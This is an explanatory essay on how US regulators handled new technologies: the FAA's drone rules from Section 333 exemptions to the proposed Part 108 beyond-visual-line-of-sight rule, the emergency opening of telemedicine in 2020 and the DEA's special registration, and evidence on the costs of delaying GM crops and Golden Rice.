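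A company with an exemption still had to apply to use a particular block of airspace, which could take 60 days. AviationPros' *It's (a) Grand! FAA Passes 1,000 UAS Section 333* describes how the FAA sped up the process in the spring of 2015. In March it began giving exemption holders a blanket authorisation to fly at or below 200 feet across most of the country, away from airports and major cities. In April it began using its analysis of earlier requests to approve similar ones.

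The effect was immediate. A study from Bard College counted 178 exemptions in April 2015, more than three times as many as in the previous five months combined. The total passed 500 on 1 June and 1,000 later that summer, and several thousand petitions were still waiting. According to Know Before You Fly, a drone safety campaign, monthly approvals peaked at 851 in March 2016, and small businesses held more than 90 per cent of the exemptions.

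The FAA's *Section 333 Authorizations Granted* lists 5,541 entries, many of them nearly identical requests to photograph houses, inspect roofs or survey building sites. Unlike a supersonic test authorisation, these let operators do the industry's ordinary paid work. The FAA therefore learned about the main use of drones while the general restriction was still in place. Handling thousands of similar petitions probably also gave its staff their own reason to want a general rule.

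In December 2015 the FAA opened a register of small drones. HSToday reported more than 181,000 registrations soon afterwards. Most of the exemptions came later, so the FAA had a way to link drones to their owners before commercial flying became common.

### What Part 107 allowed

The general rule, Part 107, followed in 2016. It covers drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kilograms) and originally allowed them to fly only below a set height, in daylight, within the operator's sight and away from uninvolved people. Drones must also give way to all other aircraft. These limits provided much of the safety assurance that an airworthiness certificate provides for a larger aircraft, since a light drone that a person is watching in daylight is less likely to hit anything and does less damage if it does.

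The FAA may waive most of the limits for an operator who shows that a particular flight can be safe. Pilots need a certificate, which requires a knowledge test. McNabb (2018) reported 73,673 certificates by the end of 2017, when more than 90 per cent of applicants were passing the test. The FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025) lists 481,760 certified pilots in November 2025, more than six times as many, and 453,635 commercial drone registrations.

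Permission to fly in the controlled airspace around airports also became routine. According to DroneXL (2026), the FAA approved 688,716 individual requests through its automated system between January and November 2025, about 73 per cent of them from Part 107 operators. Those operators received about 1,500 approvals a day for work that might have required a 60-day wait a decade earlier.

Growth has still been hard to measure. In 2025 the FAA forecast that the commercial fleet would exceed one million drones by the end of the year. That was more than twice the number on the register in November, though the two figures may not cover the same drones.

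### How two waivers became general rules

At first, operators needed waivers to fly at night or over people. In 2021 the FAA changed Part 107 to allow night flights generally and some flights over people. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) uses the term "crawl-walk-run" for this method, in which the agency permits operations on a small scale, collects data from them, and then widens the permission. A pilot programme from 2017 to 2020 served the same purpose.

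For example, pilots can fly at night without asking the FAA first if they have taken an updated test or training course after 6 April 2021 and their drone carries an anti-collision light visible for at least three miles.

In the same year, the FAA finished a rule on *Remote ID*, which requires most drones to broadcast their identity and location by a radio signal such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Police can use the signal to find operators, such as those who fly drones in restricted airspace. According to CSIS, the National Football League recorded more than 2,800 drones in restricted airspace near its stadiums during the 2023 season, up from about a dozen in 2017.

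Drone operators could meet all of these requirements by themselves, by buying a light, taking a course and fitting a beacon. But flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) may require changes from the pilots of crewed aircraft, who were using the airspace first and are well organised.

### Seeing an aircraft when nobody is watching

On an ordinary commercial drone flight, the operator watches for other aircraft and moves the drone out of their way. When the drone flies beyond the operator's visual line of sight, equipment has to detect other aircraft instead. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compares the available technologies.

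The most effective way for drone operators to detect crewed aircraft is *ADS-B* (automatic dependent surveillance-broadcast). A crewed aircraft works out its position by GPS and transmits it, along with its height and speed, at least once a second. A receiver on the drone or on the ground picks up the signal. One drone company told GAO that it could detect aircraft this way from a few miles off.

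That distance matters because aircraft close on one another quickly. The FAA has proposed a top speed of 87 knots for drones on routine BVLOS flights, according to FLYING Magazine's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. A drone at that speed and a light aircraft approaching head-on at 120 knots would close at about 106 metres per second. A warning at three miles would give the drone about 45 seconds to move, compared with about nine seconds if its sensor first detected the aircraft at one kilometre.

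But ADS-B detects only aircraft that transmit. US rules generally require aircraft to transmit in busy controlled airspace, and many of the lowest-flying aircraft stay outside it. Gliders and balloons may have no electrical system to power a transmitter. Crop dusters and some helicopters do not have to carry one, some military aircraft are exempt, and police aircraft may switch theirs off for sensitive work. Hills can also block the signal at low altitude.

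Other sensors can detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position, though each has weaknesses. Cameras confuse aircraft with birds, and microphones pick up wind and road traffic. Ground radar works at night but has a short range and is hard to move. Extra equipment also makes a drone heavier, so it would do more damage in a collision. Private pilots' groups nevertheless told GAO that ADS-B plus a second sensor is safest for now.

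The FAA also generally bars drones from broadcasting their position to pilots over ADS-B, partly because large numbers of drones could swamp the frequency. Remote ID is a poor substitute because it was meant for people on the ground, and a study described by GAO found that some beacons that meet the FAA's standard have only a fraction of the range of others.

By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), most of them relying on ADS-B receivers, which pick up the positions that other aircraft broadcast. The waivers are good evidence that many such flights can satisfy the agency, but weaker evidence for a nationwide rule, because the FAA reviewed each operator's plan before approving it.

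### Delivery under airline-type certificates

Companies that wanted to deliver parcels used another existing route. They obtained certificates under Part 135, the FAA's rules for charter and commuter airlines, and exemptions from requirements that make little sense for an aircraft with nobody on board. The FAA certified its seventh such drone operator in 2025, while it counts more than 2,000 agricultural drone operators. The small number of delivery firms suggests that the route suits companies with plenty of money and lawyers, though low demand for drone delivery could also keep the number down.

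Several drone companies now operate in the same airspace around Dallas and Fort Worth, often under waivers that let them fly drones beyond the operator's visual line of sight. They share flight plans through private traffic-management services, which keep their drones apart without a human air traffic controller. The FAA says it learned there that companies can effectively govern many aspects of such a system themselves after committing to a common technical standard. The agency drew on this experience in its plan for a general rule.

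### The 2025 proposal

The FAA published that plan, Part 108, on 7 August 2025. It would replace most individual waivers with two standing kinds of permission. A *permit*, which the FAA could issue quickly, would cover lower-risk operators with limited fleets and lighter drones. A *certificate* would cover operators with larger, faster or more numerous drones, who would face a fuller review and need a formal system for managing safety.

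The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* sets out the main conditions. Flights would stay at or below 400 feet, start from controlled sites and keep to an area the FAA had approved. Some drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds including their load, 24 times the Part 107 limit. Manufacturers would show a drone was airworthy by testing it against standards agreed by industry and accepted by the FAA. The company would be responsible for each flight, and the staff supervising it would not need pilot certificates.

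Operators would also have to use an *automated data service provider*, which keeps drones apart from one another and from crewed aircraft. A large operator could act as its own provider, and a small one could hire another firm. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* (2025) says that a companion rule, Part 146, would require the FAA to certify these providers and authorise each service they offer.

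The proposal would also give the FAA a steady supply of evidence. Operators would report flight hours, unplanned landings, lost connections, failures of the data service and any accident that caused more than $500 in property damage. The agency could compare results across the industry, which is harder when every operator flies under its own waiver.

### Who should give way?

The hardest dispute, over whether drones or crewed aircraft should give way, began before the proposal. In June 2021 the FAA convened a committee that included aviation organisations and the delivery companies Amazon Prime Air and Wing. In March 2022 the committee made 70 recommendations, including that crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position should give way to drones, which would reverse the rule in Part 107.

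The FAA, however, told GAO that low-flying aircraft without ADS-B, and police or military aircraft with theirs switched off, might not be able to give way. A pilot has to notice a small drone to avoid it. The agency asked the public for more advice in May 2023, then proposed a version of the committee's idea with exceptions.

| Crewed aircraft | Who gives way under the 2025 proposal |
|---|---|
| Broadcasting its position by ADS-B or an approved alternative | Drone |
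| Taking off or landing at an airport or heliport | Drone |
| In the controlled airspace around busier airports (Classes B and C) | Drone |
| Over the most densely populated areas | Drone |
| Anywhere else, not broadcasting | Crewed aircraft |

The last row affects crop dusters more than most. Their trade association, the National Agricultural Aviation Association, responded with a statement headed "at Crewed Aircraft's Peril". Its *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) argues that many of the provisions "severely endanger" low-flying crews. AOPA asked the FAA to keep the existing order of priority, which depends on how easily each aircraft can manoeuvre, and to require every BVLOS drone to be able to detect aircraft that do not transmit.

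The FAA proposed that second requirement only for drones in Class B or C airspace or over the most crowded areas. CSIS objects that population density is the wrong measure. It helps predict how many people a falling drone might hit, but it is a poor guide to how many aircraft are nearby. Like the FAA's rule for sonic booms, this one relies on a proxy, and the proxy can be low where the risk of collision is high. For example, a drone would not have to detect or give way to a crop duster flying low over empty fields without ADS-B.

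Some drone manufacturers think even the limited detection requirement is unrealistic and would rather have more crewed aircraft broadcast their positions. The dispute is partly about who should pay for drones to share the airspace. The FAA considered requiring ADS-B for all crewed flights below 500 feet but decided not to propose it because of the cost. Some pilots also worry about privacy, since the authorities could use the signals to enforce noise rules against them.

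A cheap portable transmitter might settle much of the dispute. The FAA proposed to accept one, and most of the organisations GAO interviewed liked the idea. But the agency already had a standard for a simpler beacon, and no manufacturer had produced one, partly because of the development cost. In tests in 2024, the signal from portable devices weakened depending on where and how they were placed in the cockpit. Until pilots can buy a device that works, they have the stronger safety argument, because the proposal would take away their priority before giving them a practical way to keep it.

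More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on Part 108 discussed right of way. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) reopened comments on the subject for 14 days on 28 January 2026 and asked, among other things, whether any suitable transmitters were available yet. Aviation groups disagreed. The NBAA, a business aviation group, shared the concern about giving drones priority but supported wider electronic visibility for all airspace users. Many of its members now fly drones too.

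### Missed deadlines

In May 2024 Congress tried to hurry the FAA by requiring a proposal within four months and a final rule within 16 months of the proposal. The proposal came almost 11 months late. In June 2025 an executive order set an earlier deadline for the final rule, 1 February 2026, but the FAA was still collecting comments on right of way when that date passed.

The final rule had been at the White House since July and was still under review when the statutory deadline arrived on 7 December, Ryan (2026) reported the next day in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International, which represents the drone industry, called for the rule to be published immediately and for a clear way for existing waiver holders to move to the new system. AOPA had asked for a revised proposal and another round of comments before any final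 rule.

Missing the deadline does not ground anyone, because the FAA still considers waivers and exemptions. Large companies can bear the cost of applying more easily than small ones, since they can spread it over more flights. In August 2026, *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026) reported on a new phase of trials at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders.

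Other governments moved earlier. The European Union adopted risk-based categories in 2019, six years before the FAA proposed to separate permits from certificates on a similar principle. Rwanda also had a drone delivery service well before that proposal. AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes* reports that the delivery company Zipline had passed one million commercial deliveries on four continents by April 2024, including some under FAA waivers and test programmes. That total shows that delivery beyond the test stage is possible, but not that the same rules would work over the United States, where far more private aircraft fly at low altitude than in Rwanda.

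### Chinese-made drones

Some American operators may have to replace their drones even if the right-of-way dispute ends. Part 108 as proposed would require an agreement between the United States and the country where a drone was made. Critics call this a "backdoor ban" on Chinese drones, including the widely used ones made by DJI.

Unlike the other conditions, restrictions on where a drone is made address security concerns, including whether American businesses and emergency services should depend on Chinese suppliers. A lighter drone does less damage when it falls, and a better sensor helps it avoid a helicopter, but the country of manufacture affects neither risk directly. CSIS thinks the United States should build a market of trusted American and allied manufacturers, but accepts that restrictions could raise costs and deprive businesses of very capable equipment.

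One part of the FAA's rule would allow long-distance flights, but another would prevent operators with Chinese fleets from making them. A record of safe flying would not be enough to get permission, because that would depend on an agreement between governments.

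## Why did telemedicine open up within weeks in 2020?

Telemedicine needed no new technology in early 2020, since most American doctors and patients already owned a phone with a camera. Long-distance drones, by contrast, still lack a dependable way to detect every aircraft nearby. The obstacles to telemedicine were rules on which consultations Medicare paid for, where a doctor could practise, and which drugs a doctor could prescribe to a patient seen only by video. Officials suspended most of these rules in less than a month in March 2020.

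### Rules older than the smartphone

In 1964 psychiatrists in Omaha, Nebraska, began consulting with a state hospital 112 miles away over closed-circuit television. By the end of the decade, doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital were examining patients at Boston's airport over a similar link. Both ends needed special equipment, so it made sense for patients to go to a clinic that had it.

Medicare's rural and clinic-only conditions were still based on this arrangement after patients could carry the equipment in a pocket. The American Hospital Association's *Coronavirus Update* (2020) traces them to section 1834(m) of the Social Security Act. The conditions limited only Medicare payment, so anyone could still consult a doctor from home by paying the bill themselves.

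Congress had made some exceptions before the epidemic. In 2018 it lifted the location rules for treating addiction, according to *What to Know About Medicare Coverage of Telehealth* (2026), an explainer from the health policy research organisation KFF. ("Telehealth" is the usual official word for telemedicine in the United States.) Medicare also began paying for brief telephone check-ins in 2019, but ordinary appointments stayed under the old rules.

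### A licence for every state

American doctors get their licences from individual states, and they usually need one from the state where the patient is during the consultation. A doctor in Kansas City, Missouri, can treat a patient who drives over from Kansas, but generally needs a Kansas licence as well to speak to the same patient at home by video.

Some states have joined *licensure compacts*, agreements that make it easier to practise across their borders. The compact for doctors, which issued its first licences in 2017, speeds up applications, but doctors still have to get and pay for a separate licence from each state.

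### The Ryan Haight Act

Ryan Haight was 18 when he died of an overdose of Vicodin, an opioid painkiller he had obtained from an online pharmacy. The doctor who prescribed it had never examined him. In 2008 Congress passed a law in his name that requires clinicians to examine a patient in person at least once before prescribing a controlled drug over the internet. Controlled drugs include opioids, many sleeping pills, and the stimulants prescribed for attention disorders.

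The Act made seven exceptions, according to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA, 2026), which polices these drugs. One was a *special registration*, under which the DEA would approve particular clinicians to prescribe without the visit. Congress left the details to the agency, which went years without writing them. In 2018 Congress gave the agency one year to finish, and it missed that deadline. Clinicians therefore had no way to apply for the exception.

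Another of the seven exceptions covers public health emergencies. It needed no new regulation, and it became the important one in 2020.

### Teladoc and the Texas Medical Board

State medical boards, which license and discipline doctors, could also restrict telemedicine. Teladoc, founded in Dallas in 2002, offered telephone consultations for routine complaints. The Texas Tribune (2016) described the Texas Medical Board as a 19-member body made up mostly of doctors. Members of the profession Teladoc competed with therefore helped decide what it could do.

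The dispute was over whether a doctor had to examine a new patient in person before prescribing. After a state court rejected the Texas Medical Board's first attempt to enforce such a requirement against Teladoc, the Board issued an emergency rule in January 2015 and a permanent version that spring. Mintz's *Texas Medical Board Seeks State Action Immunity Protection in Fifth Circuit Brief* (2016) describes how Teladoc then sued under federal antitrust law, alleging that the Board had behaved like a cartel, and how a judge suspended the new rule in May.

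Antitrust law normally exempts the acts of state governments. But in February 2015 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about dentists in North Carolina, that a board controlled by practising members of a profession is exempt only if the state actively supervises it. The Texas board argued that its rulemaking was exempt and that the lawsuit could seriously hamper state agencies. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department disagreed, writing in a September 2016 brief that the Board had not shown that "any disinterested state official ever substantively reviewed" its telemedicine rules.

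The Board dropped its appeal the following month. In 2017 the Texas legislature removed the requirement for a prior in-person visit, and Teladoc withdrew its suit. No court decided whether the Board had broken the law. Its members may have sincerely believed that a telephone call misses things an examination would catch, and sometimes it does. But they also stood to lose patients, and nobody without that interest had to approve the rule. The Texas reform came three years before the epidemic, so telemedicine had already begun to open up there before 2020.

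### March 2020, step by step

The health secretary declared a public health emergency on 31 January 2020. The declaration triggered the emergency exception in the Ryan Haight Act, and in March the DEA told clinicians they could use it to prescribe to patients they had never met.

Relaxing Medicare's rules took more steps. Section 1135 of the Social Security Act lets the health secretary waive certain Medicare rules when both the secretary and the president have declared an emergency. Congress added the telehealth limits to those rules only on 6 March, in an emergency spending law. President Trump made the second declaration on 13 March. Four days later the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, announced that Medicare would pay for home consultations across the country, with payments backdated to 6 March. Jones Day's *The Coronavirus Crisis* (2020) explains that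 CMS relied on the modified waiver power.

Later laws and rules widened the permission over the spring.

| Condition | Before March 2020 | During the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's home area | Mostly rural | Anywhere in the country |
| Patient's location during the consultation | Clinic, hospital or other approved site | Anywhere, including home |
| Equipment | Two-way video | Telephone alone for some services |
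| Who could bill | Doctors and some other professions | Any clinician eligible to bill Medicare |
| Services covered | A limited list | About 140 more |

CMS's *MEDICARE TELEMEDICINE HEALTH CARE PROVIDER FACT SHEET* also shows that officials left some rules formally in place but chose not to enforce them. The emergency law seemed to require an existing relationship between doctor and patient, so the health department promised not to audit for one. It also waived penalties under the medical privacy law for clinicians who used everyday apps such as FaceTime or Skype in good faith. Medicare paid the same for a video consultation as for an office visit, which mattered to clinics whose patients had just stopped coming in.

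Licensing rules were harder for the federal government to suspend. The Wisconsin Hospital Association (2020) reported that the health secretary had waived the requirement for an in-state licence, but that CMS had not explained how the waiver would work. The waiver applied only to federal programmes, and state licensing laws remained in force. Nearly every state then relaxed its own rules by emergency order.

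Medicare announced wider telemedicine coverage eleven days after the law of 6 March. It did not wait for new evidence about video consultations, because waiting rooms had become dangerous. The FAA, by contrast, has to establish that a drone will not hit a helicopter, and an emergency does not make that easier to show.

### How much did people use it?

Telehealth visits in traditional Medicare, the part the government runs directly rather than through private plans, rose 63-fold, from about 840,000 in 2019 to 52.7 million in 2020 (Samson, Tarazi and colleagues, *Medicare Beneficiaries’ Use of Telehealth in 2020*, 2021). Patients were at home for 92 per cent of the 2020 telehealth visits. Telehealth accounted for only about 5 per cent of all visits that year, and the total number of visits fell by 11 per cent.

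How far it replaced lost appointments depended on the kind of care. The changes below, from 2019 to 2020, follow from the study's figures.

| Kind of care | In-person visits lost | Telehealth visits gained | Share replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health and addiction | 12.9 million | 9.8 million | 76% |
| Primary care | about 60 million | 25.6 million | 43% |
| Other specialists | about 107 million | about 16.5 million | 15% |

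Psychiatrists can do most of their job by talking, unlike surgeons or eye doctors. In-person visits to other specialists had nearly recovered by the end of 2020, but in-person mental health visits stayed at about half their earlier level or less.

The 63-fold rise is a poor measure of how much telehealth use the law had been preventing, because the epidemic increased demand in the same weeks as the rules changed. Rural patients offer a partial check, because Medicare already covered their telehealth visits in 2019 if they took them from a clinic. The study's growth rates imply that rural patients had roughly 55 telehealth visits per 1,000 people that year, compared with about 13 in urban areas. So coverage made some difference, but few people used a service that required a trip to a clinic.

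Use after the emergency is better evidence. According to CMS's *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026), 48 per cent of patients who received a service that telehealth could have provided in 2020 had at least one telehealth service that year. The share fell to 34 per cent in 2021, 29 per cent in 2022 and 25 per cent in 2023. It was still 25 per cent in 2024, then fell to 23 per cent, or about 6.4 million people, in 2025. Kyles (2026), in *Telehealth claims continue to fall, as eligibility wavers*, suggests that the government shutdown that autumn might explain the 2025 drop.

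KFF describes recent telehealth use as nearly double the pre-pandemic level, but its baseline is the first quarter of 2020, which includes the surge in late March, so the increase since 2019 must be larger. KFF also found that 26 per cent of urban patients used telehealth in 2024, compared with 19 per cent of rural patients, for whom Medicare had reserved the service for two decades. The lower rural use may be partly due to worse internet connections.

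### Six extensions and two lapses

The waivers were due to end with the public health emergency, which lasted until 11 May 2023. By then, Congress had begun extending them, usually as part of a much larger spending law.

| Date of law | Home consultations covered until |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | 151 days after the emergency ended |
| December 2022 | 31 December 2024 |
| December 2024 | 31 March 2025 |
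| March 2025 | 30 September 2025 |
| 12 November 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| 3 February 2026 | 31 December 2027 |

The gaps in the last rows are the two lapses. On 1 October 2025 the government shut down because Congress had not passed a budget, and Medicare's old limits on where patients could receive telehealth returned the same day, as Foley & Lardner's *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities Have Expired* (2025) reported. Mental health patients kept their permanent coverage for telehealth at home, but a requirement for periodic in-person visits took effect.

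CMS told its payment contractors to hold telehealth claims in case Congress restored the coverage. Some clinics charged their patients in the meantime. The November law renewed the permission without expressly covering the previous six weeks, according to The National Law Review, but CMS confirmed that it would pay claims from that period. AAFP, the family doctors' association, then told practices to submit the held claims and refund patients who had overpaid.

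The second lapse had even less to do with medicine. Foley & Lardner's *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities* records that the Senate passed the necessary bill on 30 January 2026 with a change to Department of Homeland Security funding. The House was not in session to approve the change, so coverage lapsed until the bill became law on 3 February.

### The special registration arrives

The DEA's emergency permission also lasted beyond the emergency. In early 2023 the agency proposed to restore much of the in-person requirement. Patients who had seen a doctor only by video would have lost access to stimulants and the strongest opioids, and could have received only a 30-day supply of most other controlled drugs before an in-person visit. More than 38,000 people and organisations commented, and the DEA extended the temporary rules instead. It has extended them four times, most recently to 31 December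 2026.

On 2 December 2026, the DEA published a final rule creating the special registration, more than eighteen years after Congress provided for it. The rule takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the agency does not expect to open applications until about 15 June. The final rule, *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), therefore keeps the temporary authority in force until 15 August 2027, in effect a fifth extension. Clinicians who apply by that date may keep prescribing while they wait for a decision.

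US law sorts drugs with an accepted medical use into Schedules II to V, and Schedule II drugs are the most tightly controlled. An ordinary special registration will cover Schedules III to V, which include many sleeping pills and buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction. An advanced registration will add Schedule II drugs, such as stimulants and strong opioids. *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule* (Kuntz, 2026) lists the seven eligible specialties, which include psychiatry, paediatrics and oncology. Registered clinicians also need a $55 DEA registration for each state where they have patients, and state licensing laws still apply.

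The DEA abandoned several of its January 2025 proposals after receiving 6,475 comments. These would have limited telemedicine to half of a clinician's Schedule II prescriptions and required the clinician and patient to be in the same state for those drugs. The agency also dropped a proposal that clinicians check prescription databases nationwide, which it accepted was impracticable. Clinicians must instead check the databases of the patient's state, their own state, states that share data with either, and any other state where they have reason to believe the patient could fill the prescription.

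ATA Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, welcomed the rule but called the last part of that requirement open-ended. It also objected that primary care doctors remain excluded from the advanced registration. This exclusion could matter in places without a psychiatrist, though those doctors can still prescribe these drugs to patients they have examined in person.

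### Why the old rules did not come back

In 2019, few patients would have noticed if Congress had left the telemedicine rules alone, but by the time the emergency ended, millions had arranged their care around home consultations. Reimposing the in-person rule for controlled drugs would have cut some of them off from their medicines. Psychiatric News' *New Rule Allows Controlled Substance Prescribing Via Telehealth—Permanently* (2026) gives this as the reason the DEA repeatedly extended the exemption.

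Doctors' interests had also changed. In 2015, a Texas practice could lose patients to a telemedicine company. After 2020, the practice was probably offering its own video appointments and billing Medicare for them. *Medicare telehealth coverage renewed for two years* (Henry, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' organisation, now campaigns for permanent coverage.

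Officials also had six years of claims, which were better evidence than forecasts and showed that use had fallen and then levelled off. Disputes over quality, cost and fraud continued. The evidence may also have affected the official cost estimates. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what bills will cost, put the two-year extension in the December 2022 law at about $2.4 billion. Lobbyists told Inside Health Policy that this was lower than earlier estimates, perhaps because the CBO had begun to treat some telehealth as a substitute for office visits. The CBO may have had other reasons.

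Budget estimates help explain why Congress has kept renewing the coverage without making it permanent. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a think tank, estimated that permanent expansion could cost $25 billion over ten years (Becker's Hospital Review, *Permanent telehealth expansion could cost Medicare $25B over 1 decade*). At $2.5 billion a year, a two-year extension would appear in a bill as $5 billion. Five such extensions would cost the same $25 billion, but no single bill would show that total. When a House committee unanimously backed a two-year extension in 2024, Axios (2024) reported that the cost made a permanent one unrealistic.

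The CBO estimates that the current extension will cost $3.8 billion, and it has not yet scored the main bill for permanent coverage. In January 2026 the AMA asked lawmakers to seek a new kind of estimate that would count long-term savings, such as those from fewer emergency visits (AAPP, *AMA Seeks New CBO Scoring It Says Would Justify Permanent Telehealth*, 2026). The think tank saw some merit in temporary renewals because each expiry gives Congress a chance to review the research and find savings elsewhere, but the two lapses did not serve that purpose.

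Some emergency permissions ended. Most states let their 2020 licensing orders expire, and many patients then had to travel to keep an out-of-state doctor or find another one. Reliance probably mattered less for licensing because fewer people depended on the orders, and because each state was deciding whether to let outside doctors compete with its own.

### Australia's permanent version

Australia started from a similar position. Its public insurance scheme, also called Medicare, had paid for video consultations with specialists since 2011, but mainly for patients outside the big cities. In March 2020 the government introduced temporary payments for telephone and video consultations and within weeks extended them to the whole population. It made most of them permanent from 1 January 2022.

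The permanent rules were narrower than the first emergency ones. Since July 2020, Medicare has generally paid for a remote consultation with a family doctor's practice only if the patient has been seen there in person in the previous 12 months. Some groups, including homeless people and babies, are exempt. The condition gives established practices some protection from companies that offer only telemedicine, but it also means that somebody at the practice has examined the patient fairly recently.

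Australian ministers had two advantages over their American counterparts. They could add consultations to the list of insured services by ministerial instrument, without a new act of parliament. Australia had also replaced state registration of doctors with a national scheme in 2010, so a doctor in Sydney could treat a patient in Perth without a second licence. American health officials moved just as fast in March 2020, but the power they used expired with the emergency, and only Congress could replace it.

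## What did the delays cost, and what did they prevent?

Australia's rule that patients must have visited a practice within the past year blocks some remote consultations that would have gone well and some in which the doctor would have missed something. Any restriction on a technology involves this trade-off. A stricter rule allows fewer harmful uses but blocks more safe ones, unless the regulator also gets better information.

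The harm from keeping a safe product off the market is harder to see than the harm from allowing a dangerous one. Doctors can examine people injured by a product, and journalists can interview them, but usually nobody can identify the people who are worse off because a product was unavailable. A ban also limits experience with the technology, so estimates of the ban's harm have to rely on data from trials or from places that allowed the technology. Their accuracy depends heavily on whether those data apply to the place that banned it.

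### GM crops

There is plenty of evidence on GM crops from other countries, where farmers have grown them since 1996. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) combined 147 studies that compared GM and non-GM soya, maize and cotton on farms or in field trials, and averaged the percentage differences. The profit figures account for the higher price of GM seed.

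| Average difference from non-GM crops | All GM crops | Insect-resistant | Herbicide-tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | +22% | +25% | +9% |
| Quantity of pesticide | −37% | −42% | +2% (not significant) |
| Spending on pesticide | −39% | −43% | −25% |
| Farmer's profit | +68% | +69% | +64% (not significant) |

The overall averages combine two traits with very different effects. Of the 121 results on pesticide quantity, 108 came from insect-resistant crops, although farmers plant herbicide-tolerant crops more widely. The 37 per cent reduction is therefore mostly a finding about Bt maize and cotton. Kathage (2014), who had earlier worked with Qaim on Bt cotton, defended the pooling by arguing that public debate and regulation also treat GM crops as one category. That is a fair reason to publish the average, but not to base a decision about a particular crop on it.

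Europe's losses were probably smaller than the averages suggest. Klümper and Qaim also estimated that, other things being equal, yield gains were about 7 percentage points higher for insect-resistant crops, 14 points higher in developing countries, and 12 points higher in studies published in journals. For an insect-resistant maize like MON810 in a rich country, these estimates imply a gain of about 18 per cent in journal studies based on simple farm comparisons, but only 6 per cent in similar studies outside journals. Journals may prefer striking results, though Klümper and Qaim doubted this and pointed out that the non-journal studies include campaigners' reports, some of them below ordinary scientific standards. They found no significant effect of industry funding.

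The US National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) warns that farm surveys may also overstate the gain from Bt seed, because farmers who adopt it may have other advantages over their neighbours, such as better land or more credit. The committee also found no change in the growth rate of American yields after the switch to GM seed. A modest benefit could still have gone undetected, since a 6 per cent gain spread over 15 years of adoption would add only 0.4 percentage points a year, and weather moves harvests by much more.

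The committee examined almost 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that GM crops on the market posed a greater risk to health than conventional ones. No long-term study had tracked people's health according to how much GM food they ate. But the committee compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten GM food for two decades, with those in western Europe, where restrictions meant they mostly had not, and found no pattern suggesting that GM food caused disease.

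GM crops caused some problems on farms. Weeds in many places evolved resistance to glyphosate, the herbicide most GM crops tolerate, and an important cotton pest in India evolved resistance to two Bt proteins. The National Academies called such resistance a major agricultural problem, but found no conclusive evidence that GM crops had caused wider environmental damage. European farmers avoided some of the resistance by not planting the crops. The risk of resistance could justify conditions on planting, such as the plots of non-Bt crops that American regulators required to slow resistance in insects, but it is a weak reason to block nearly every crop. If Europe's freeze was meant to protect health, it now looks like a mistake. For governments that wanted to protect a style of farming, yield and safety data cannot settle whether the freeze was right.

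### Golden Rice

The largest claim about harm from delay concerns Golden Rice, which scientists modified to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds hundreds of thousands of children a year, and about half of them die within a year of going blind. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million disability-adjusted life-years to ten years of delay. This unit counts healthy time lost to illness as well as to early death.

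They assumed that Indian farmers could have started growing the rice in 2002. They used a pessimistic forecast, in which the rice would save about 204,000 of the roughly 2.3 million life-years lost to the deficiency each year. They also discounted future benefits by 3 per cent a year, so a life-year saved later counts for less. On those assumptions, a programme that began in 2002 and continued indefinitely was worth 5.57 million life-years. Starting ten years later reduced that to 4.14 million, and the difference is the 1.4 million. Without discounting, the loss would be about 2 million.

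The starting date is the weakest assumption. Anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and rice researcher Dominic Glover called the idea that Golden Rice was basically ready in 2002 "silly", according to Washington University in St. Louis' *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers*. Seeds reached the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines only in 2001, and breeders then had to cross the trait into local varieties. Stone's article *Bringing a Superfood Down to Earth* reports that, more than 14 years later, the best of these still yielded less than the same varieties without the trait.

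Golden Rice also had technical problems in India. In *Molecular and Functional Characterization of GR2-R1 Event Based Backcross Derived Lines* (2017), Bollinedi, Gopala Krishnan and colleagues found that a version bred into Swarna, a popular Indian rice, made plenty of beta-carotene but grew into dwarf plants with a drastically reduced yield. The inserted DNA had disrupted one of the plant's own genes. Indian farmers would have had little reason to grow this version even if it had been legal.

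Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that regulation had caused part of the technical delay. Because authorities approve each insertion event separately, at great expense, developers had worked on one event at a time instead of testing several in parallel. The Indian failure partly supports this argument, since breeders with several events could have dropped the bad one sooner. Nobody knows how much time they would have saved. If regulation caused only the last five of the ten years, the same method gives a loss of about 660,000 life-years, less than half the published figure.

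Stone and Glover also doubted that the rice would reach the children who needed it. Many poor families have no rice land, and commercial farmers had little reason to plant the crop. The Philippines had meanwhile halved childhood vitamin A deficiency with conventional nutrition programmes. Wesseler and Zilberman answered that the deficiency remained common in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, where such programmes had not been enough. They had also relied on a 2012 feeding study of Chinese children, which found that the body uses beta-carotene from the rice efficiently. The journal that published the study retracted it in 2015 because the researchers could not document proper ethics approval and consent, although it did not say the measurements were wrong.

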